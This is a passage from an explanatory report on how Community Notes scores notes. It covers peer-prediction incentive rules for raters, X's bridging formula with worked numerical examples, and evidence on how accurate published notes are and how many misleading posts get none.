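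Raters also have to match a verdict that requires support across viewpoints rather than a simple majority. To score well, a left-wing rater must consider what would persuade someone on the right, not just predict what other left-wing raters will say. This may make raters fairer than if they considered only what their own side wants. However, a rater who knows that a true note will offend one side still has a reason to reject it or not rate it.

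The cut-off also leaves some room for dissent. A rater with 40 matches in 50 could disagree with the next ten verdicts and still have a score of 0.67. Once raters are comfortably above 0.66, an extra match gains them no influence in the second round, so they can rate unpopular notes honestly. Newcomers, who are also trying to earn five points, have much less room to disagree.

Finally, the rewards for matching a verdict are small. Volunteers earn no money for it, and many probably never think about their score. But one public comment on Community Notes submitted to the Oversight Board (2025) recommends achievement systems, contributor levels and personal statistics such as helpfulness ratings to keep volunteers active. These might well attract more raters, but they would also give people more reason to guess the verdict.

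### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

Economists and computer scientists have looked for reward rules that remove the conflict. Their work on peer prediction also assumes that nobody can check the answers, but it doesn't simply reward people for matching. It aims for a rule under which each person does best by answering honestly if everyone else does too. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The reward can be money, points or course marks.

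Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The organiser uses a rater's answer to work out what someone who honestly held that opinion would predict about another rater's answer, then pays the rater according to how accurate that prediction is.

In the earlier example, 20% of notes are good and raters judge 75% of notes correctly. A rater who likes a note should therefore expect about a 46% chance that another rater likes it, and a rater who dislikes it should expect about 29%. The organiser can score these forecasts with the formula 1 − (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the other rater likes the note and 0 otherwise. Raters who like the note score 0.75 points on average if they say so and 0.72 if they say they dislike it. They no longer have to pretend to agree with the likely majority, because the organiser has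 already allowed for most notes being bad.

For this to work, the organiser has to know how common good notes are and how raters' opinions are related. Raters must share this knowledge and expect one another to be honest. Even then, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everybody in the example always answers "not helpful", each earns about 0.92 points per note, while honest raters average only 0.78. Nobody could gain by being the first to answer honestly.

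Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know these probabilities. Each person gives an opinion and also predicts how other people will answer. The opinion earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an opinion = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. In the example, 75% of raters like a good note, but they predict on average that about 41% will, so liking it scores about 0.60. For a bad note, 25% like it and the average prediction is about 32%, so liking it scores −0.26. Someone who likes a note and thinks there is a 43% chance that it is good can expect to gain about 0.11 by being honest and to lose about 0.29 by lying.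 If X had simply rewarded raters for matching others, the same person would have done better by lying.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested Prelec's method with questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. The researchers had invented a third of the items. People who claimed to recognise invented items received lower scores. Paying participants according to their scores made them more truthful.

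Prelec's approach can also help decide which answer to accept. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes experiments that treated unexpectedly popular answers as more likely to be true. This could correct some shared errors. If 30% of raters spot a trap, they may realise that most people will miss it, while the others expect everyone to agree with them. The right answer would then be more popular than raters predicted, even though most of them got it wrong.

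The truth serum's guarantee holds only for a very large number of respondents who start from the same general beliefs. Political opponents may not share those beliefs, and many notes attract few ratings. Later versions work with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that one of them gives the highest possible reward to people who all blindly give the same answer. Predicting other people's answers is also extra work for raters. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, doubt that platforms will want to collect these predictions, partly because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

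### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a rule for work that takes effort, such as checking images for adult content. They wanted to make sure that people couldn't earn as much by approving everything as by looking. Their solution relies on each person doing several tasks. In its simplest form, the reward for rating a note is:

reward = agreement on a shared note − agreement across two different notes

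Agreement is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. For the second term, the organiser compares one rater's answer about one note with the other rater's answer about a different note. Honest raters should agree more often about the same note than about unrelated ones, because only the same note gives them a common reason to agree. The correction resembles Cohen's kappa, which also removes chance agreement, but here it determines what people earn.

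If both raters always answer "helpful", they earn 1 for agreeing on the shared note but lose 1 for giving the same answer about the two different notes, so the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If only one of them does this and the other is an honest rater who calls 62% of notes "helpful", they will agree 62% of the time on the shared note and 62% of the time across different notes, so the reward is still 0 on average. Tossing a coin also earns 0 on average, for the same reason.

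Careful raters earn a positive reward on average. If 70% of notes are good and both raters judge 80% correctly, they will agree on 68% of shared notes. Each will call 62% of notes "helpful", so they will agree across different notes about 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). The average reward is the difference, about 0.15 points per note, which the organiser can scale up as needed to compensate raters for the effort of reading.

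Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest, careful work is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium earns raters more. They also showed that if each task has even a small chance of going to a trustworthy rater, honest, careful work is essentially the only equilibrium.

The proof assumes that there are only two possible answers and that raters who make an effort are right at least half the time. It also assumes that tasks are similar and independent, and that raters don't know whose answers the organiser will compare with theirs. Notes fit the similarity assumption poorly, because raters can see that one concerns an election and another a fake concert ticket.

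The reward also becomes tiny when almost every item has the same correct answer. If 99% of notes were good, careful raters in the example would earn only about 0.007 points each per note. The platform would have to multiply this by a large factor to make reading the notes worthwhile, and a rater would then lose many points for one unlucky disagreement. Moderators who look for rare violations among ordinary posts would have the same problem.

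### Answers that nearly match

Offering more than two answers creates a new way for raters to cheat. On Community Notes, they can choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A rater who finds a note "somewhat helpful" has reason to think that another rater found it "helpful", and might choose "helpful" to match.

Suppose that people find 40% of notes helpful, 25% somewhat helpful and 35% unhelpful. Two honest raters give the same answer on about 64% of shared notes and on about 34.5% of pairs of different notes. Each rater's score is the difference, 0.295. Now suppose that both say "helpful" whenever they mean "somewhat helpful". If one honest rater would have said "helpful" and the other "somewhat helpful" on 24% of shared notes and 20% of pairs of different notes, those answers now match. Each rater's score rises to 0.335, even though their ratings no longer distinguish helpful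 notes from somewhat helpful ones.

Shnayder and colleagues solved this with a rule called correlated agreement. The organiser finds which pairs of answers occur together more often on the same note than on different notes, and counts every such pair as a match. In the example, "helpful" and "somewhat helpful" form such a pair, so raters earn 0.335 whether they answer honestly or merge the two answers. The rule guarantees that no strategy earns more than honesty and that answering without looking at the note earns less, but it doesn't always give raters a reason to preserve fine distinctions.

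The researchers checked how often this matters for 104 questions, using 325,523 grades that students gave one another's work in 17 online courses. Paying only for exact matches would have been safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Correlated agreement is safe for all 104 if its assumptions hold, though for about half of them students could have merged some grades without losing anything.

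The organiser must know which answers tend to occur together, or learn this from a large number of tasks. The pattern must also be the same for every pair of raters. This might not be true for political notes, where a "helpful" rating from one camp could make a "helpful" rating from the other less likely.

All these rules also assume that raters want the highest average score. A cut-off such as 0.66 changes their incentives, because a rater just below it may take risks that a rater well above it would avoid. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) seeks rules under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. Such rules would also cover rewards that depend on a cut-off.

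Peer prediction also assumes that raters care about the reward and not about the result of their ratings. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of someone who misreports the quality of a restaurant to bring it more customers. A rater who badly wants a note to appear under a politician's post has a similar motive, which may be too strong for any feasible number of points to outweigh.

### Shared cues that cost nothing

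Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a more general problem. Earlier theories assumed that each rater learned only the one thing the organiser wanted to know about an item. But a student grading an essay can see its length and count its spelling mistakes without following the argument. If all the students grade by length, they will agree almost perfectly.

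A rater of notes might use the presence of a link to a government website in the same way. Suppose half of all notes are good, half contain such a link, and the two are unrelated. Honest raters judge 80% of notes correctly. The table gives each person's average points per note if everyone behaves alike.

| What every rater does | Points for simple matching | Points under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule |
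|---|---|---|
| Reads the note and answers honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always answers "helpful" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0 |
| Approves notes with a government link | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule stops raters from gaining by always answering "helpful", but raters who only check whether a note has a link score nearly three times as high as honest ones and do almost no work. They score well because they always agree about the same note but only half the time across different notes, which looks to the organiser like excellent judgement.

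Gao and colleagues proved that this problem affects every scoring rule that uses only raters' reports, works for groups of three or more and doesn't require the organiser to know in advance how opinions are distributed. For each such rule, there is some situation in which raters who must make an effort to judge quality would all be better off following a worthless cue. Reports alone don't show what raters are looking at, so a cue that produces the same pattern of answers as real judgement earns the same reward without the effort.

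Raters may not always find such a cue. Shnayder and colleagues point out that a cue is attractive only if it produces enough agreement and varies enough between items. In the example, raters who relied on a link that appeared on only 5% of notes would earn 0.095 points, about half as much as from honest reading. Raters also have to settle on the same cue, which they might do without discussion if each gradually notices which habits produce matches.

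Experiments have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people answered truthfully under peer-prediction rules and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the encouraging studies offered many possible answers, which would have made it harder for people to coordinate.

Community Notes requires support across viewpoints, which would protect it against raters who judge a note by which side it criticises. If left-wing raters approve every note that criticises the right, and right-wing raters approve every note that criticises the left, the two groups won't agree with each other. But raters on both sides might trust a polite tone or an official link. Raters who relied on these would match many final verdicts and get high rater helpfulness scores without checking whether the source supports the note.

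### Why a few checks can do better

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks. An expert judges a random selection of items, and raters earn a reward for matching the expert on those. They get a fixed payment for the rest. Because raters don't know in advance which items the expert will judge, they have a reason to take care over all of them. They also have no reason to follow other raters' habits, because their pay doesn't depend on agreeing with each other.

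The minimum rate of checking depends on how much effort honest work takes and how much it improves a rater's chance of matching the expert:

minimum share of items to check = cost of effort ÷ (expected reward for honest work when checked − expected reward for the best lazy strategy when checked)

Suppose a rater earns 1 point for matching the expert, and the effort of reading a note carefully is equivalent to losing 0.03 points. An honest rater matches the expert 80% of the time, and someone who follows the link matches 50% of the time. The organiser must then check 0.03 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), or 10%, of notes.

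Gao and colleagues proved that, for all the rules they examined, adding peer prediction to spot checks never reduces the number of checks needed and can increase it. Suppose the organiser uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for the unchecked notes instead of a fixed payment. Raters who follow the link then earn 0.50 on each of these notes, compared with 0.18 for honest raters. The organiser would have to check about 56% of notes before honesty paid everyone better than following the link, and most of the extra checking is needed to offset the incentive created by the peer-prediction rule.

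Dasgupta and Ghosh rejected random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. Their objection is strongest when experts are expensive and each check tests only one worker. But if fifty people have rated the same note, one expert judgement can test all fifty. The organiser can also check fewer notes by raising the reward for each match. In the example, a reward of 10 points per match would reduce the minimum checking rate from 10% to 1%, although raters might resent losing so much on a single disagreement.

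Gao and colleagues describe a system in which students graded one another's work and teaching assistants spot-checked a sample. Two of the three researchers had helped build it, and they reported that it worked well over three years in a large class. Another proposal uses even fewer expert judgements by arranging students in layers. Experts check only the top layer, and each student below is compared with someone in the layer above. Every student must know their own layer, and those in the top layer face stricter scrutiny than the rest.

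The theory assumes that the experts make only random mistakes. A biased expert would teach raters to copy the bias, just as a biased majority does. This is a particular problem for Community Notes, which relies on agreement between people with different perspectives instead of on professional fact-checking. X could limit the checks to notes about facts that are easy to verify, such as the date of a photograph, but raters who noticed this would have no extra reason to rate the other notes carefully.

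## How Community Notes calculates a note's helpfulness score

If Community Notes relied on a plain vote, the side with more raters would win. Suppose 90 left-wing volunteers and 10 right-wing ones rate a note that embarrasses the right, and all vote with their own side. The note gets 90% approval. With the numbers reversed, the same note would get 10%. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, recall in the interview *The Making of Community Notes* that a note in the early pilot needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a threshold the note in this example would have met.

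*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter, 2022) describes how bridging replaced this vote. Bridging rewards support from people who usually disagree. X still uses the same core formula.

### The formula

The model treats each rating as a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

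Leniency is a rater's general tendency to approve notes. Viewpoint is a positive or negative number that the model assigns to every rater and every note. The model multiplies the rater's number by the note's and adds the product to the predicted rating, which raises the rating if the two numbers have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

If the average rating is 0.2, and a rater with a leniency of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.7 rates a note with a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5, the predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5), or 0.95. For an equally lenient rater with a viewpoint of −0.7, it is 0.25. The note's helpfulness score is 0.3, the part of its approval that the other terms don't explain.

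The algorithm is not given labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It starts with rough values for every number, compares its predictions with the real ratings, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the sum of the squared errors. Raters who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint values, and which side gets the plus sign is arbitrary. X repeats this process every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters (Laprevotte, *Needs More Ratings*, 2026).

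Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for publication at 0.40. They rejected notes scoring −0.08 or below and labelled those in between "needs more ratings". X now also requires a note's viewpoint score to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and "helpful" ratings to outnumber "not helpful" ones by a minimum margin.

### A worked example

Suppose the overall average is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (so leniency is 0), and their viewpoints are either 0.7 or −0.7. Leave out penalties for now. If everyone at 0.7 rates a note 1 and everyone at −0.7 rates it 0, a perfect fit requires:

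0.2 + helpfulness + 0.7 × note's viewpoint = 1

0.2 + helpfulness − 0.7 × note's viewpoint = 0

Adding the two equations gives a helpfulness of 0.3, and the note's viewpoint is then about 0.71. The note falls below the 0.40 helpfulness threshold and exceeds the viewpoint limit. The equations are the same whether one side has 10 raters or 10,000, so adding raters to that side doesn't change either value.

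If 85% of each side rates the note 1 and the rest rate it 0, the best prediction for both sides is 0.85. The note's helpfulness is then 0.65 and its viewpoint is 0, so it passes easily. For any approval rates on the two sides, helpfulness in this example is their average minus 0.2, and viewpoint is their difference divided by 1.4.

| Approval on one side | Approval on the other | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Result |
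|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.71 | Fails both tests |
| 85% | 85% | 0.65 | 0 | Passes |
| 100% | 25% | 0.43 | 0.54 | Fails on viewpoint |
| 95% | 30% | 0.43 | 0.46 | Passes |

The last row may be surprising, because 70% of one side didn't find the note helpful. The formula gives both sides equal weight, but it doesn't require a majority on each. X's other rules might still stop such a note.

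### Why the penalties differ

The real algorithm doesn't minimise the errors alone. It minimises this total:

squared errors + 0.15 × (squares of the average, leniencies and helpfulness scores) + 0.03 × (squares of the viewpoints)

The penalties keep the numbers small unless the ratings justify larger ones. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the lowest-penalty way to explain a rating usually relies heavily on viewpoint.

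This matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose many raters at 0.7 have all called it helpful and nobody at −0.7 has seen it. If their ratings are 0.8 above the average, a helpfulness of 0.8 would fit them perfectly, and so would a viewpoint of about 1.14 with no helpfulness. The first has a penalty of 0.096 and the second 0.039, but the model chooses the combination with the smallest penalty, 0.028, which is a helpfulness of 0.23 and a viewpoint of 0.81. With a helpfulness of only 0.23, the note stays unpublished.

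If the penalties were equal, the combination with the lowest total penalty would be a helpfulness of 0.54 and a viewpoint of 0.38. The note would then pass both tests without any ratings from the other side.

Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they cared more about precision than recall. They thought that publishing poor notes would put Twitter's reputation and the community at risk. As a result, an excellent note has to wait if only one side has rated it. Laprevotte also points out that another "helpful" rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can lower its helpfulness score, because the model then attributes more of the support to viewpoint.

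### Why notes with few ratings score low

The same penalty holds back new notes. Laprevotte calculates that under X's current settings it works as if nine imaginary raters had each found the note exactly as helpful as the rest of the model predicted:

helpfulness score = average surplus × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

The surplus is how far a rating exceeds what the model predicts from the overall average, the rater's leniency and the two viewpoints. In the example with 85% approval on both sides, the average surplus is 0.65. The note would score 0.23 after 5 ratings, 0.41 after 15, which passes the threshold, and 0.55 after 50. Even if every rater called the note helpful, it would need 9 ratings to pass.

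This is the correction for noise described at the start of the report, which pulls scores based on little evidence towards the average. It also makes it harder for a small group to get a note published. But many good notes never collect enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the main conditions except the 0.40 threshold, and found that about a third would pass it if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. Most of them probably won't, since 69% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from eligible raters after the third day.

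Small language communities are at a disadvantage. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, so the shortage of raters seems to explain the gap.

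Under this formula, a favourable rating can also lower a note's score. Suppose the note with 15 ratings and a score of 0.41 is rated helpful by another volunteer, who is so lenient that the model predicts a rating of 0.8. The surplus is only 0.2, which pulls down the average, and the score falls to just under the 0.40 threshold. If X hadn't yet published the note, this rating would delay it.

### The checks X has added

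A published note would stay published after that rating because X applies a stability margin. Once a note has passed at 0.40, it stays up unless its score falls below 0.39. Without the margin, notes close to the threshold would keep appearing and disappearing as ratings came in.

X also delays notes before they first appear. As of March 2025, the delay was between 30 and 180 minutes, according to Community Notes. If a separate model predicts that a note is likely to lose its status, X holds the note longer to collect more ratings. The model can only delay a note, and X still uses the bridging score to decide whether to publish it.

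Between the main model's two rounds of scoring, X filters out raters with low rater helpfulness scores. In the pilot, the filters at this stage removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. X also runs versions of the model on particular regions and topics. X skips the filter in the topic versions because it would leave them with too few ratings.

Raters select tags to explain their ratings. If an unusually large number of them select the same complaint about a note, X raises the threshold for that note. X also runs a calculation similar to the main one to find notes that raters with different viewpoints consider harassment or abuse.

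X treats complaints about accuracy more carefully, because people often call a note incorrect when they merely dislike its conclusion. It estimates how likely each rater was to tag a given note "incorrect" anyway, so a complaint from someone who usually likes such notes counts for more than one from a predictable opponent. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of X's technical guide, a note needs a higher score if the tag is surprisingly common among raters who seemed unlikely to choose it. If the signal is strong enough, X can block the note entirely. X also uses a related "low diligence" filter to catch notes that raters fault for errors or for missing, unreliable or irrelevant sources.

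These checks bring the score closer to accuracy, but they still depend on raters noticing the problem.

In February 2025 X also made it easier to reject notes that both sides dislike. It now rejects a note if at least three people on each side have rated it, each side's average rating is 0.4 or less, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. Averages of 0.35 and 0.20 are low enough, for example, but 0.40 and 0.30 are not, because their mean is 0.35. The change is meant to clear bad notes from the queue so that volunteers can spend their time on better ones.

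Another filter uses randomly invited raters. Volunteers normally choose which notes to rate, so a note's raters may be the people with the strongest feelings about the post. X therefore also shows some notes to contributors at random. Community Notes announced that, to protect against manipulation, it would compare the two groups' ratings and act if a note was about to pass but scored significantly lower among the random raters. Random selection helps because people who agree to rate the same note can't arrange for X to pick them.

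### The second scoring model

In November 2025 X began testing a second way to score notes, the "Gaussian Model", by showing the notes it selected to a random group of users. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) describes this as a response to criticism that notes appear too slowly.

The Gaussian Model runs after the main model and can publish notes with fewer ratings. Like the main model, it places each rater's viewpoint on a single line. It has its own threshold, so its scores aren't comparable with the main model's threshold of 0.40. X can therefore publish a note that the main model would not yet have published, and a published note may not have reached a helpfulness score of 0.40 in the main model.

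### Publishing notes by precedent

In November 2026 Laprevotte proposed a different way to publish notes sooner. X would still use the viewpoint and leniency that the model has calculated for each rater. But it would decide whether to publish a new note by comparing the evidence for it with the evidence X had when it published earlier notes, instead of relying on the new note's helpfulness score.

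For each side of the viewpoint line, the rule measures four things:

- the strength of support, adjusted for each rater's leniency
- the strength of opposition, adjusted in the same way
- the number of ratings
- the number of ratings from people far from the centre

Laprevotte's rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions. Its evidence must be at least as good on all eight measures as the evidence for each of five notes X has already published. No rejected note may have evidence at least as good as the new note's on all eight measures. The new note's total support must reach a minimum equivalent to about eight typical ratings. The note must still meet the other three conditions if one more rater opposes it as strongly as the rule allows. The earlier notes can be on any topic, because the rule compares only their ratings.

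Under this rule, another supportive rating can never cause a note to fail, as long as the raters' calculated leniency and viewpoints stay the same. A note also doesn't need to collect extra ratings to outweigh nine imaginary ones.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, using only the ratings available at each moment. X published 91,670 of these notes and the rule would have published 105,019, with 69,074 in common. If X had used the rule alongside its existing system, it would have published 39% more notes. Notes that both systems published would typically have appeared about an hour earlier.

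Laprevotte left the randomly invited raters' ratings out of the rule, so they provided a separate check. Of these raters' "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the extra notes, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 92.0% for notes selected by both X and the rule. The extra notes were therefore about as well liked as those that only X published, but less well liked than X's published notes as a whole (90.8%). These figures measure approval by a fairer sample of raters, but a false note could also win that approval.

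There is a stronger case for publishing more notes than for replacing X's formula. When Laprevotte compared the rule with a version of the Gaussian Model that had a lower threshold, the notes that only the Gaussian Model added did about two percentage points better with random raters. X might therefore get similar results by adjusting a model it already has. About a third of the notes the rule added early failed its test once more ratings had arrived, so X would have to keep rechecking them. The rule also makes it harder for hostile raters to suppress a note but easier for coordinated raters to promote one.

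Relying on precedent also carries old mistakes forward. If X once published five bad notes on thin evidence, a new note with equally thin evidence could meet the main requirement. Adding published notes to the list can only make that requirement easier to meet, though adding rejected notes makes the veto stricter.

### What the score measures

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) calls the helpfulness score a note's "latent quality", while *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) says the score reflects perceived helpfulness. The second description is more accurate because ratings are the formula's only input, so a false note that everybody rates as helpful would get a high score.

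The score measures how much raters approve of a note after the model has adjusted for their leniency and for one line of disagreement between them. The model uses the line that divides raters most, which on X mostly matches the split between the political left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries in which X's viewpoint numbers agreed with independent measures of ideology.

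People also disagree in ways that party doesn't explain. Wojcik and colleagues used one line because they had little data and a second hardly improved the predictions. They expected to add more as the system grew, but X's models still use one. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is enough by hiding 2% of the ratings and predicting them from the rest. The typical error was 0.377 without any viewpoints and 0.309 with one line. A second line improved the predictions further, reducing the error to 0.290, but a third reduced it only to 0.289.

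They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Notes about Covid and Ukraine lie furthest from its centre. When they recalculated raters' positions using only ratings on other topics, positions on the second line still helped to predict how people rated Covid and Ukraine notes. This is strong evidence that there is a second kind of disagreement. The evidence that it is about institutions is weaker, because the second line in this test only partly matched the one in the full data.

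Disagreement on the second line makes a large difference to whether X publishes a note. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically. X published 71.5% of the notes that caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

Adding a second line to the formula wouldn't by itself get these notes published, because their helpfulness scores are low in both versions. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both lines or whether support across either is enough. Requiring both would reduce the number of published notes, while accepting either would increase it and let through some notes that people who trust institutions, or people who distrust them, strongly dislike.

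### Agreement as a sign of truth

X's designers argue that agreement between opponents is good evidence of accuracy. Baxter says that people who have often disagreed tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. A note's opponents have a reason to look for its mistakes, so their approval is better evidence that the note is accurate than approval from its supporters.

Suppose half of all notes are accurate, and raters on the side a note favours approve 90% of accurate notes and 80% of inaccurate ones. Suppose also that raters on the other side approve 50% of accurate notes and 5% of inaccurate ones. If one rater from the favoured side approves a note, the chance that it is accurate is about 53%. If one rater from each side approves it, and they judge independently, the chance is about 92%. Approval from the other side's rater alone would give about 91%.

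Twitter's early tests also suggest that bridging selects better notes than a plain vote. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw a note selected by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes selected by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Respondents from both parties also found the notes selected by bridging more helpful, Republicans by about ten percentage points and Democrats by about three.

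Twitter used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's result may have been partly luck. In a new survey in April 2022 the reduction was 26%, although that survey also used a lower cut-off for notes. Both surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds about claims that volunteers had already identified as potentially misleading, and neither measured accuracy directly.

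Agreement between the two sides is weak evidence of accuracy when both make the same mistake. If raters on both sides approve 90% of accurate notes and 80% of inaccurate ones, approval from one rater on each side raises the chance that a note is accurate only from 50% to about 56%. This could happen with a popular myth, or with a note about a company that everyone dislikes. Baxter acknowledges that raters are less demanding on subjects where everybody agrees, and says that bridging almost works better on polarising subjects.

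A lack of agreement is much weaker evidence that a note is false. In the first example, raters from both sides would approve only 45% of accurate notes. One side may reject a true note because it is badly written or unwelcome. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27% of notes about scams but only 7% of notes about elections. This difference does not show that election notes are four times less likely to be true.

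X's designers reply that a correct note has little value if it doesn't inform anyone. Coleman argues that publishing notes that one side considers unfair could also reduce trust in all other notes. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, treats the same trade-off as a weakness and suggests that people may trust notes partly because the system so often publishes no notes on controversial subjects.

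Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different goals. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the distinction between fact-checking, which tries to establish the truth from evidence, and Community Notes, which relies on consensus. Holding back a true note that one side rejects makes sense if the goal is to persuade people on both sides, but it is a failure if the goal is to correct false posts. The helpfulness score can't be used to tell that failure from a correct decision to hold back a bad note.

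### What Meta discloses

Meta describes its system only in general terms. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, the company uses only past ratings to work out which volunteers usually disagree. A volunteer has to rate 10 notes before their ratings count. A note can disappear and reappear for two weeks after publication as new ratings come in, and then its status locks.

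Other users can like or dislike a published note, but this doesn't affect its status. The author of a post can request another review of the note by different volunteers. The note stays up during the review, and Meta removes it if these volunteers agree that it isn't helpful.

Meta's page doesn't give the formula, the threshold for publication, the penalties or the number of lines of disagreement in the model. Meta built its version on X's open-source algorithm, so the basic calculation is probably similar, but Meta may have changed any of the settings. X publishes its code and ratings, so Andreou and Sirivianos could test whether one line of disagreement was enough. Meta says it is still working out the best way to share information about how its system works.

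## How accurate published notes are and how many false posts get none

X scores notes from ratings alone, so outside checks are needed to measure their precision (the share of published notes that are right) and recall (the share of misleading posts that get a note). Community Notes has shown good precision in the one subject where experts have checked it closely, but its recall is low in every sample.

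### Expert checks of published notes

In the best-known check, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) had medical professionals judge a random sample of 205 notes on Covid-19 vaccines. The professionals rated about 97.5% of them entirely accurate, which Laprevotte reports as 98% and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) as 97%. Given the sample size, the true share for vaccine notes could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%.

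Vaccine safety is probably a favourable subject for X's notes because it has a large research literature, so volunteers can find good sources and doctors can tell whether a note reflects them. Claims about a politician's motives or a video from a war zone are harder to write notes on and to judge.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) allows a rougher check across all subjects. It covers posts that X users asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 of these posts true or false, in almost equal numbers. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts rated false and 1.6% of those rated true. At those rates, about 19% of the displayed notes were on posts that Grok rated true.

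A note on a true post isn't necessarily wrong, although this result looks much worse than the vaccine one. Wack and Warren classed 37.4% of the displayed notes on such posts as adding context or correcting a side detail without disputing the main claim. That leaves about 12% of notes in direct conflict with Grok, which may itself have been wrong. In a test they cite, which used 188 posts, an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. The share of wrong notes is therefore probably below 12%, although comparing notes with Grok misses cases where both made the same mistake.

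The same figures suggest that volunteers do most of the selection when they choose which posts to write notes on, and that the ratings then improve it. Volunteers wrote notes calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Among the notes displayed after rating, the ratio was more than 4 to 1.

A wrong note can do damage even if it is never published, and a count of errors in published notes would miss it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of large crowds in Boston to 2017. The clip was from a "No Kings" protest in October 2025. X never published the note, but screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that he later deleted.

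### Small crowds against professional fact-checkers

Community Notes relies on ordinary people being able to judge facts. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) tested this on 207 news articles in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Facebook's algorithms had flagged the articles for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

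Godel and colleagues (2021) got a less favourable result. They had members of the public and professionals judge 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, and collected 12,883 ratings. Neither a simple vote nor a machine-learning model that combined the public's ratings did as well as the professionals. Both methods worked best with people who knew a lot about politics. Wirtschafter and Majumder (2023) also stress this limitation in *Future Challenges for Online, Crowdsourced Content Moderation*.

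The time limit may explain part of the difference, because the public has few reliable accounts to compare a new story with. Community Notes usually operates under the same conditions, so the second experiment may be the better guide to breaking news. Professionals also often disagree with each other, so matching them is a lower standard than it sounds.

Both experiments also differ from Community Notes because the researchers chose what people rated. Volunteers on X choose for themselves, often for political reasons. Mohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that this need not lower quality, since people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others and their flags were about as good. They also cite a study that found substantial agreement between Community Notes contributors and professional fact-checkers.

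Some of that agreement comes from volunteers using the professionals' work. About one note in twenty cites a fact-checking source, and the share is higher on sensitive topics. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checks, volunteers may have less to cite, and the accuracy of older notes would then be a poor guide to that of new ones.

### How many notes appear, and how late

According to Wirtschafter and Majumder, X published about 4% of notes before it opened the system to all American users in October 2022, and 12.5% in the months afterwards. The share reached 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. Laprevotte's counts imply 10.7% for notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta's figure of about 6% is lower than all of these except the 4% from X's pilot.

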